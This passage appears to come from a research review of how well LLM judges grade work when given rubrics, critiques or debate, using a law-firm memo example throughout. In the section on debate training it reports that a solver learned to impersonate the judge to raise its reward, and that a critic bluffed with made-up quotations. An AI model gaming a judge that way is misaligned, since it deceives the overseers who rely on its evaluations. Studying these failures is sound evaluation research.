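This is even clearer for requests that call for a refusal. Various judging methods got 25% to 39% of the safety pairs right with self-written rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics. In one case, a model's rubric for an inappropriate request was a checklist of the requested details, so a refusal failed it.

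#### Changing the author and the judge separately

The results above could still mean that models are bad at using their own rubrics. To check this, the team had a Gemini model and two annotators with experience evaluating language models judge 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric.

| Judge | Human-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92% | 61% | 31 points |
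| Gemini | 83% | 54% | 29 points |

Replacing the rubric's author made a difference of about 30 points, compared with 7 to 9 for replacing the judge. People with a poor rubric did worse than a model with a good one. With only 100 pairs, the true difference between the judges could be close to zero, but chance can't explain a 30-point drop.

If 92% is a rough ceiling, Gemini 3 Flash closed about 81% of the gap with human rubrics and 4% with its own. That ceiling favors the rubrics because the people who set it were using them. Nobody measured people's accuracy without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether the Gemini-written rubrics lowered it or just failed to raise it. The two annotators weren't specialists in every subject, so the comparison is between people and a model rather than between experts and non-experts.

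A good rubric doesn't guarantee good judging either. Even with human rubrics, the models in the larger test got at least about 15% of the pairs wrong, although some of the preferences are debatable. One judge marked a response as failing the expert's requirement to provide a complete replacement for a piece of code, but still preferred it because its explanation was better. Another marked both responses as failing one of the expert's essential requirements and picked the one that met more of the remaining criteria.

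#### When a different rubric changes little

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, found that a judge could grade almost the same way with either of two rubrics. They collected over 1,300 model-written proofs for 272 university mathematics problems. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs, most of them presumably only within their own field. Two models drafted and checked a pair of rubrics for each problem, and the experts then refined both. The expert rubric allows steps that are trivial to a specialist. The course rubric follows an undergraduate syllabus and penalises using advanced theorems without deriving them.

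GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course rubric. Its mean absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.13 under the expert rubric and 0.14 under the course rubric. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that more detailed instructions have diminishing returns.

That claim is stronger than the comparison supports. Both rubrics were specific to the problem, experts had worked on both, and there was no condition without a rubric. The result therefore shows only that switching between these two rubrics made little difference, not whether having a rubric helps. The human graders also used only the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course rubric perfectly should have agreed with them somewhat less. GPT-5.2 Pro may have ignored the new instructions, or few proofs may have broken the extra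 rules.

More worryingly, the judges still missed many bad proofs with the expert rubric. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. A rubric can require that an argument be free of logical gaps, but the judge still has to follow the argument to find one. Since the experts accepted any valid approach, no rubric could list every step in advance. The lease memo is easier in this respect because its fatal flaw is a single missing fact that an expert can name.

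### Clarifying a generic rubric

A generic rubric contains no answer to the particular task, so the judge has to supply one. It may still be a useful starting point for writing a more specific rubric. *RubricBench* compared five methods of generating rubrics. The method that began with a set of general criteria written by people recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, while the other four recovered 26% to 48%.

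*Agreement Without Alignment* tested, with five model judges, whether a generic rubric improves when the parts that judges interpret differently are reworded. In SummEval, one of its datasets, three experts rated news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The same guidelines apply to every summary. An editor model split the guidelines into separate clauses and rewrote the ones that caused the most disagreement among the judges, without seeing any expert ratings.

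Agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change (Kendall's tau changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

The experiment had a good control, in which the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those that had not been selected. This hardly changed how much the judges agreed with each other. Their agreement with people was slightly higher than after the targeted edits, on SummEval and on two other datasets of medical conversations and ordinary dialogue, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Targeting the disputed clauses therefore made the judges agree more with each other on SummEval, but there is no sign that it made their grades better.

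On the other two datasets, the targeted edits had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. This isn't surprising for the medical conversations, because the editor changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which affected 15% of the test items.

An editor without expert ratings has to guess what an unclear clause meant. Suppose judges disagree about whether a memo "states" a condition if it only cites the relevant schedule by number. The editor could decide that the citation is enough, and every judge would then pass the memo. But the senior lawyer might have meant that the client must be able to understand the condition without opening the lease. The firm can use the judges' disagreement to find what to ask her about, but it can't conclude that the editor guessed correctly just because the judges agree after the edit.

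### Rubrics that the judge writes itself

Rubrics that models wrote for themselves usually added only a few points of accuracy in *RubricBench*. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, and asking it to revise them made almost no difference. Two criteria picked at random from each human rubric raised its accuracy to 75.4%, and eight raised it to 85.3%. Two of the five generation methods produced more than 14 criteria per request, but in all five, over half of the criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Some of the unmatched criteria may still have been reasonable, because the matching was strict and done by a model.

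An average near zero can hide large effects in both directions. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, studied two small models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on pairs in which the worse response was more polished. They sampled five self-written rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them for how well they captured the request and distinguished the better response from the worse one. They then compared 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one bad one:

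| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A model can therefore sometimes write a rubric that makes its own judgements considerably more accurate, but it is hard to tell which rubrics will do so. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by whether they separated the better response from the worse, so the selection relied on knowing which response was better, and a judge of new work wouldn't know that. Qwen's 13.7-point gain is what it could achieve with a very good selector.

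Kawabata and Sugawara labelled a rubric as helpful if it moved a model's judgement towards the known correct choice, and misleading if it moved the judgement away. They then trained one copy of the model to write helpful rubrics and another to decide whether to use a rubric. If the second copy rejects the rubric, it judges the pair of responses without one. Across four benchmarks, Qwen's average accuracy was 78.5% with this method, compared with 74.7% for a trained judge without rubrics and 75.6% with ordinary self-written rubrics. Tulu's was 58.3%, compared with 55.0% and 52.8% respectively.

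Bad rubrics also reduced the trained judge's accuracy much less. When the proportion of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the trained judge's fell from 76% to 70%. But the training used thousands of pairs with known preferences, so people supplied expertise through the labels instead of the criteria.

Rubrics written by the larger Qwen3-32B raised Tulu's average to 70.4%, far above anything Tulu achieved with its own rubrics, but raised Qwen3-8B's only to 78.4%. Unlike in *RubricBench*, the rubric writer was given both responses before writing, and the prompt asked for questions that would clearly distinguish the better one. A strong model can therefore work out which response is better and write questions that lead the judge to it. When that happens, the weaker judge is mostly following the stronger model's verdict.

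#### Refining the list until it separates the responses

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a more systematic way for models to write rubrics. A model first drafts criteria and checks them against several sample responses. If more than two responses satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones. If most drafts of the lease memo satisfy "Explains the right to leave", the model might replace it with criteria on the clause, the deadline and the conditions. The model also discards redundant criteria and ones that seem to reward worse responses, and stops when it has trouble producing new criteria. The final weights keep closely related criteria from dominating the score.

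Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), who borrow some of its prompts for their benchmark *Prosa*, say it improved both judge accuracy and the stability of reward modelling on several open-ended tasks. So the poor self-written rubrics in *RubricBench* don't show that models can't write better ones. Splitting criteria that nearly every response satisfies is a sensible way to find differences between responses, but it may not find a flaw they all share. If every draft of the lease memo omits the repairs condition, comparing the drafts won't reveal the omission, so the model must already know about such conditions to notice it.

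*Prosa* shows that model-written rubrics can look convincing without any evidence from people. GPT-5.2 wrote criteria for 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese after seeing answers from three strong models. After the team filtered out about a third of the criteria, three model judges ranked 16 models in the same order. With holistic scores, the two judges that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 positions.

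But nobody compared the rankings with human grades. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also supplied reference answers for the rubrics and were among the 16 models ranked, so the criteria may favour the points those two tend to make. If so, the judges would agree in favouring them, because they all used the same criteria.

### Testing the author and the judge together

The law firm can find out where its rubric's benefit comes from by extending the 100-pair control in *RubricBench*. The firm needs rubrics from three kinds of author (a senior lawyer, a layperson and a model) and three kinds of judge (a second lawyer, another layperson and a model). Each judge grades with each kind of rubric and without one, which gives twelve conditions.

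The authors write their rubrics from a set of practice leases. Judges then grade new memos on those leases, along with memos on leases that no author has seen. Suppose both sets are equally difficult and the firm gets these results:

| Rubric's author | Second lawyer, practice leases | Model, practice leases | Layperson, practice leases | Layperson, new leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 82% | 73% | 62% | 62% |
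| Senior lawyer | 83% | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| Layperson | 81% | 72% | 63% | 63% |
| Model | 82% | 74% | 67% | 66% |

The layperson-written rubric adds only one point to the layperson's accuracy, so having a list to work through helps little. The lawyer's rubric adds twelve points on the practice leases but only four on new ones. About eight of the twelve points therefore came from what the lawyer had found in the practice leases, and the rest came from guidance that also applies to new leases, such as an instruction to read the schedules. On new leases, the model's rubric is as useful as the lawyer's, so the firm could use it and save the lawyer's time.

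Scoring 74% on the new leases too would have been much better evidence that the layperson was verifying, because the rubric couldn't have contained the answers. The firm could also plant flaws that the rubric doesn't mention. A layperson who has learned to check leases should catch some of them, while one who only compares the memo with the rubric will catch no more than they would without it, and may catch fewer.

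For a fair comparison, the rubric authors must not see the test memos, or they will write criteria to fit the memos' flaws. The lawyers who supply the gold labels must not have written or seen any of the rubrics. Every author should have the same information, time and length limit. The firm should use several authors of each kind, because one senior lawyer may happen to write unusually clear criteria. If a model judges with its own rubrics, the firm should also include rubrics by a different model, to separate the effect of using one's own rubric from the effect of what models know.

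To show that a rubric helps laypeople more than it helps lawyers, the firm has to compare the two groups' gains in accuracy. If the results in each condition are independent, detecting a difference between two gains takes about twice as many memos per condition as detecting a difference of the same size between two accuracies.

Lin's results are a reason to add one more condition, in which judges receive a correct memo by the senior lawyer but no criteria. If laypeople judge as accurately with that memo as with her rubric, the criteria add nothing beyond her answer, and the firm could have her write the memo instead.

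## Written critiques as help for the judge

A judge applies the same rubric to every memo on a lease, while a critique makes a claim about one memo. The critique about the repairs schedule directs the layperson to one page of the lease, where they can check the claim in a few minutes. A rubric line can be irrelevant or carry the wrong weight, but a critique can be false, and a layperson who believes a false critique will reject sound advice. A true critique can also distract a layperson, who may spend fifteen minutes on a small error in the notice period and never reach the repairs schedule.

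### Finding more flaws and giving worse verdicts

An experiment on critiques therefore has to count the real flaws the judge finds, the false flaws the judge accepts, and the correct final verdicts. Suppose a layperson grades 100 memos, 30 with a serious flaw and 70 sound. A model then writes three critiques of every memo, including the sound ones, and a similar layperson reads the critiques and grades the same memos.

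| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed memos rejected for their real flaw | 12 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Sound memos rejected for a false flaw | 7 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Correct verdicts | 75 of 100 | 62 of 100 |

With critiques, the layperson finds eight more flaws but rejects 21 more sound memos, so accuracy falls by 13 points. If a second lawyer gets 85% right, the critiques recover −130% of the gap between the unaided layperson and that lawyer.

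The choice of memos can hide this. If all 100 memos had been flawed, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy from 40% to 67%. If *p* is the proportion of memos that are flawed,

change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in flawed memos rejected) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in sound memos rejected),

with both rises measured as percentages of their own group. Here they are 27 and 30 points, so the critiques improve accuracy only if more than about 53% of the memos are flawed.

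The firm might want the critiques anyway. A missed flaw can cost the client five years' rent, while rejecting a sound memo means a lawyer has to look at it again. But the firm can weigh these errors against each other only if somebody has counted the false alarms.

### Early results on summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test from OpenAI. The researchers trained a model to criticise short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labellers listed as many flaws as they could find and rated each summary from 1 to 7. When assisted, they saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. Labellers found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries without help and 78% with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

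This shows that critiques changed the labellers' judgements, but not that the judgements became more accurate. The lower ratings are an improvement only if the summaries deserved them, and labellers who adopted false critiques would have produced the same figures. The largest increase was in minor flaws.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques help people find flaws in summaries deliberately written to mislead. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the reported flaws were valid, and accepted 71% of those found with critiques and 73% of those found without. But labellers with critiques reported more flaws, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Because every summary was flawed, the test couldn't measure how often critiques make people reject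 a good one.

The team first tried to measure accuracy directly, by having people compare answers and treating the combined verdict of five unaided people as correct. Human-written critiques improved accuracy significantly, while the small improvement from model-written critiques was within the noise. The team dropped the design because it needed so much labelling. Treating the five people's verdict as correct could also understate the benefit of critiques, because a judge who used one to find a flaw that the five had missed would be marked wrong.

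In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. To keep the bugs difficult, they asked the contractors to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, mostly on ratings of critiques of this altered code. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per piece of code.

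The models also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints than people did. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. For each piece of code, their system generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised.

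A higher λ selects longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. The team did not know which setting would help judges most, because testing this would have required collecting data and training a model separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. People can therefore filter out some of a critic's false claims, at least if they are programmers who can run the code. A layperson checking a legal claim about a lease has no equivalent way to test it.

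The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, so contractors might have found more faults in them even without the critiques. The comparison shows that a critic can select answers worth a second look, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a critique on the judge.

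### Critics and judges on code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge solutions by stronger ones and measured the accuracy of the verdicts. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a solution is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from a few examples and must produce exactly the right grid. The model that wrote each solution also acted as its critic and could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the solution alone, with its author's defence, with one critique, or with a full debate between author and critic.

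The table shows the gains in macro F1, in percentage points:

| Critic | Judge | Task | One critique, against the solution alone | Full debate, against the author's defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | +1.4 |
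| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | −0.2 |

The gains are statistically significant for the top three pairings but not for the bottom two. For those two, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 3 to 5 points or more, so debate may still provide a smaller benefit.

A single independent critique gave most of debate's benefit. In the three pairings that improved, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The gain doesn't seem to come from extra text or computation. On code, showing the judge two independently written solutions, each with its author's defence, made no detectable difference for the Qwen3.5-35B judge and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro F1 by 5.6 points.

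The percentages of wrong verdicts show more clearly what the critiques did:

| Judge | Judge alone | Critic alone | Judge with one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 21.8% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.6% |

In the first three rows, the critic was much more accurate than the judge alone, and with the critiques the judge became about as accurate as the critic. In the last two, the critic had little or no advantage in accuracy over the judge. The gpt-oss critic was wrong more often than its judge working alone.

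The judges therefore added very little to the critic's own verdict, like the laypeople who did no better than the model advising them. A firm that trusted the critic could use its verdict directly, without a judge.

#### Checking a claim or taking it as testimony

One programming problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The solution ruled out only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critique, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the solution. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge confirmed it, found that a tree with three nodes could not total 3 because the minimum was 5, and rejected the solution.

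In another case, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when *n* = 0. In its table of checks, the gpt-oss judge credited the program with a special rule for *n* = 0 that did not exist, and it passed the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had done so 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from between 61% and 67% to between 25% and 53%. These two judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as an opinion instead of checking it against the code. The other three judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. Nobody compared Claude's labels with human ones, but a reviewer that was consistently a little strict or lenient would not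 explain such a large drop for gpt-oss.

#### A weak baseline makes critiques look better

The benefit of a critique also depends on how well the judge does without it. When the team replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the gain from one critique fell from 18.5 points to 4.6. Macro F1 with the critique stayed at about 0.85, but it rose from 0.661 to 0.801 without the critique.

Part of the original gain came from the prompt. Under it, the judge had to treat the author's defence as biased and find a specific input on which the solution failed, and it sometimes invented one. In one case, the judge described how a program would corrupt its own data, although the line just above the supposed error prevented this. With a simpler prompt, the 35B judge's unaided macro F1 rose to 0.746, and the gain from one critique fell to 10.1 points. An experimenter could therefore make a critique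 look more valuable than it is by giving the unaided judge bad instructions. But the simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse, so each judge needs its own best prompt before the comparison.

### When a critique helps

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that a critique helps when the critic classifies solutions more accurately than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. They recommend testing both conditions on a small labelled sample before using a critic. In their five pairings, both conditions were met or both failed, so the data can't show what happens when only one is met.

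In principle, a judge who can tell a critic's true claims from its false ones could benefit even from a critic with worse overall accuracy. For example, a critic of the same 100 memos might correctly name the flaw in 24 of the 30 flawed ones but report a false flaw in 28 of the 70 sound ones. The critic, and a layperson who copies it, would be right 66% of the time, compared with 75% for the unaided layperson. But a layperson who checks each claim, and accepts 22 of the 24 real flaws and only 6 of the 28 false ones, would be right 86% of the time. None of the five judges was much more accurate than its critic, so this benefit remains hypothetical.

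How well judges can do this depends on how convincing the false claims are. Critics wrongly objected to 1–3% of correct logic solutions and 4–16% of correct programs. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the examples in a logic puzzle expose a false objection, while a faulty account of how a program runs can look plausible to a judge who isn't running it. In one such account, the critic skipped the line that reduces a counter and concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. When the author pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the account.

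A judge can't rely on a critic's silence either. The critics endorsed between about a fifth and half of the wrong solutions.

### Critics trained to win over a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train their critics, but a critic that learns from a judge's verdicts may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve difficult mathematics problems, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed, weaker judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the version with debate, the same model also learned to act as a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

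Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. The paper describes this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, but that gap is between trained solvers, not between a judge and an expert.

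The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. The judge's accuracy fell fastest with no critic, more slowly with one critique, and most slowly when the solver could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the solver became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a single critique. A reply gave no advantage with the normal judge, much as further argument made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. A reply may therefore be worth adding when a judge is too weak to check a critique on its own.

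With the weakened judge and no reply, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and added bold type and capitals. The judge was easily swayed but still did better than with no critic, so even a bluffing critic can be useful if the alternative is a solver that has learned to impersonate the judge. But critiques like these would serve a layperson badly when assessing a single memo.

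Even with the normal judge, critiques grew much longer in early runs without a word limit, and the critic won on almost every problem, so the team capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Kenton and colleagues expect critics trained this way to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. A drawback of the cap is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

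A critic that can identify the right verdict may still be unable to convey it to the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. In earlier work on summaries, Saunders and colleagues similarly found that a model's direct estimate of whether an answer was flawed separated honest answers from misleading ones better than its critiques did.

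### What would have to be shown for fuzzy tasks

Most of this evidence comes from code, logic and mathematics. In code, one real bug is enough to make a solution wrong, so the judge only has to decide whether the critique is true. A judge of a legal memo must also decide whether the flaw matters, since a memo that omits the landlord's registered address could still be safe to send. An experiment would have to show that critiques bring laypeople's verdicts closer to experts' overall verdicts, not just that they lengthen the list of faults.

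It would also have to show that a non-expert can check the claims. A layperson can open the schedule and see whether it mentions repairs, but can't test a claim like "A court would probably refuse to enforce this clause" and can only decide whether to trust the critic. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective areas. The critic's advantage over the judge should also be measured on the memos, since a model that is good at finding bugs may be no better than the judge at spotting bad legal advice.

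*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) provides a little evidence from open-ended tasks, including HealthBench. It tested judges that wrote their own critique before or after giving a verdict, and used the verdicts to train other models. The trained models generally did best when the verdict came first, particularly with less capable judges. One explanation in the paper is that an inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict that follows. An outside critic's critiques could have a different effect. Still, the result is another reason to record a judge's verdict before showing any critique.

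Unreliable gold labels are another obstacle. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the solutions labelled wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the solution. They traced the difference to faults in the benchmark. One task counted both the start and end dates, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten days, but the test required nine. Correct solutions therefore failed, and judges who accepted them were marked wrong. An automated review found at least one fault in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Labels for fuzzy tasks are probably even less reliable.

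The law firm could adapt its sandwiching test to critiques, with a mix of sound memos and memos with planted flaws. Lawyers who haven't seen the critiques would grade the memos, and other lawyers would then mark each critique as true or false and serious or minor. This second step would catch cases where the critic found a real flaw that the first lawyers had missed. The judges should be people, because both 2026 debate experiments used model judges and people have their own weaknesses, such as the confirmation bias seen in the sandwiching experiments.

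Separate groups of laypeople would grade the memos with no critique, with the model's critique, with a deliberately false critique, or with only the critic's verdict. If the verdict alone raised accuracy as much as the full critique, the laypeople would be following the critic's opinion rather than checking its claims. It would be better evidence for critiques if laypeople accepted true ones far more often than false ones, and if their verdicts were more accurate than both the critic's and laypeople's unaided verdicts. If the firm also planned to train a model on those verdicts, it would need to repeat the test with memos and critiques optimised to persuade the laypeople.

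## Accuracy gained for the time and money spent

Laypeople spend time reading critiques and lawyers spend time writing rubrics, so the law firm needs to know what each extra correct verdict costs. It can plot each judging method's accuracy against its cost per memo. One method dominates another if it is better on accuracy or cost and no worse on the other. The firm can ignore dominated methods. The rest form the cost-accuracy curve, and the choice among them depends on how much a correct verdict is worth.

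The calculation should include four costs. Writing the rubric costs the same however many memos the firm grades with it. Grading takes minutes or tokens for every memo, and adjudication takes a lawyer's time whenever judges disagree or are unsure. The firm also needs gold labels to measure each method's accuracy. These can cost more than everything else, but RAND's cost comparison left them out. By the earlier calculation, detecting a three-point advantage for item-by-item grading takes about 1,300 memos. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to grade each one, the labels alone take about 217 hours.

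### A curve for one judge

Zhang's comparison of ways to split an answer recorded tokens as well as accuracy. These are the figures for Opus 4.6 on ASQA, where the labels penalise omissions:

| What the judge split | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (holistic) | 85.0% | 493 | On the curve |
| Candidate | 77.8% | 570 | Dominated by holistic grading |
| Reference | 97.5% | 631 | On the curve |
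| Both | 90.0% | 852 | Dominated by splitting the reference |

Splitting the reference used 138 more tokens per answer than holistic grading and raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Each additional correct label therefore took 138/0.125, or about 1,100, extra tokens. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $3.75 per million output tokens. At that price, 1,100 tokens cost less than half a cent. Even at ten times that price, an extra correct label would cost about four cents.

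Total tokens are only a rough measure of cost, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, they cost five times as much. Splitting the candidate used only 16% more tokens than holistic grading, but it raised the judge's typical output from about 150 tokens to 250, so at a five-to-one price ratio it would cost about 44% more.

The curve also depends on the labels used to measure accuracy. By Zhang's looser standard, splitting the reference was less accurate than holistic grading, so holistic grading would dominate splitting.

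A method can also look good only because nobody tried a better alternative. On 50 of the ASQA answers, Zhang tested two longer holistic prompts, which used about 565 tokens per answer instead of 480 and raised Opus's accuracy from 88% to 94%. They used roughly 1,400 to 1,500 extra tokens per additional correct label, which is not much worse than splitting the reference. The gain is only three answers, but it suggests that a better holistic prompt might provide some of the same benefit.

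### Other ways to spend the same budget

If item-by-item grading makes five model calls per memo, comparing it with one holistic call doesn't show that grading by item was the best use of the four extra calls. The firm could have spent the same money on a stronger judge, longer reasoning, or averaging five holistic grades.

On ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite, a lightweight model, got 86.8% right when it decomposed the reference, slightly more than the stronger Opus 4.6 got with the standard holistic prompt. The firm could therefore get similar accuracy from a model that is normally much cheaper.

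Averaging repeated grades helps less if a judge keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose each grade has a typical error of two points, and the errors on repeated holistic grades of the same memo have a correlation of 0.8. By the earlier formula, averaging five grades only reduces the typical error to 1.83 points. If the errors on five separate criteria have a correlation of 0.3, averaging those grades reduces it to 1.33 points. Decomposition does better here only because its errors are less correlated, and the firm would have to check that they are.

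*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) points out that grading every item the same number of times wastes calls on items where the judge's score barely varies. Using more of the calls on items where the score varies more makes the average steadier for the same money, but it doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared several of these options directly. Small Qwen 3 models picked the better of two responses from RewardBench, a public set of pairs with known preferences. The team measured computation as well as accuracy, and showed each pair in both orders. These are the percentages the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, got right:

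| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Average | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Rubric in the prompt | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |
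| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven graded examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |

On average, combining several verdicts tripled the computation and raised accuracy by less than one point. Neither this method nor the seven examples is on the curve of best trade-offs between accuracy and computation. Reasoning gave the highest average accuracy, and the team concludes that it is the better use of computation. But the rubric stays on the curve because it gained the most accuracy per unit of extra computation, about 18 points compared with 13 for reasoning.

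On safety, the rubric gave higher accuracy than reasoning and used less computation. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is to apply a policy with specific conditions. They say that the rubric's advantage on safety holds across model sizes, but in their own results the smallest model was less accurate with the rubric (44.0%) than with reasoning (48.1%) or a plain verdict (47.8%).

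The computation figures exclude writing the rubrics and almost certainly exclude Sonnet's work on the reference answers. The judge used each rubric to give a single verdict on a pair, so the experiment tests rubrics as guidance for an overall judgment rather than as criteria to be scored separately. The table has no results for reasoning and a rubric used together. In Lin's examination experiment, more reasoning made almost no difference once the judges had a detailed scoring guide, so combining the two may improve accuracy by less than the sum of their separate gains.

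### When a rubric repays the expert's time

Suppose the senior lawyer takes *W* minutes to write a rubric for one lease, and *g* minutes to grade a memo herself. With the rubric, a cheaper judge grades each memo at a cost equal to *c* minutes of her time, and she regrades a fraction *q* of the memos. Grading *n* memos takes *ng* minutes if she does everything herself. With the rubric, it costs *W* + *n*(*c* + *qg*). The two costs are equal when

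*n* = *W* / (*g*(1 − *q*) − *c*).

As before, suppose the expert takes three hours to write the rubric and ten minutes to grade a memo. If the judge were free and she regraded nothing, the rubric would save her as much time as it took to write after 18 memos on the same lease. A layperson who spends 15 minutes per memo at a fifth of her hourly rate costs as much as 3 minutes of her time. If she also regrades one memo in five, which averages 2 minutes per memo, the net saving is 5 minutes per memo and the break-even point is 180/5, or 36 memos.

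With a model as the judge, *c* is close to zero. Even if it reads a 30,000-token lease five times, once for each criterion, the input costs about 11 cents at Gemini 3.8 Flash's price. The break-even point is then about 23 memos.

Validating the method raises these break-even points. If the lawyer spends 2,000 minutes grading 200 memos for the validation, and the firm spreads that time over 20 leases, the method has to save another 100 minutes per lease. The break-even point becomes 56 memos for the layperson and 35 for the model.

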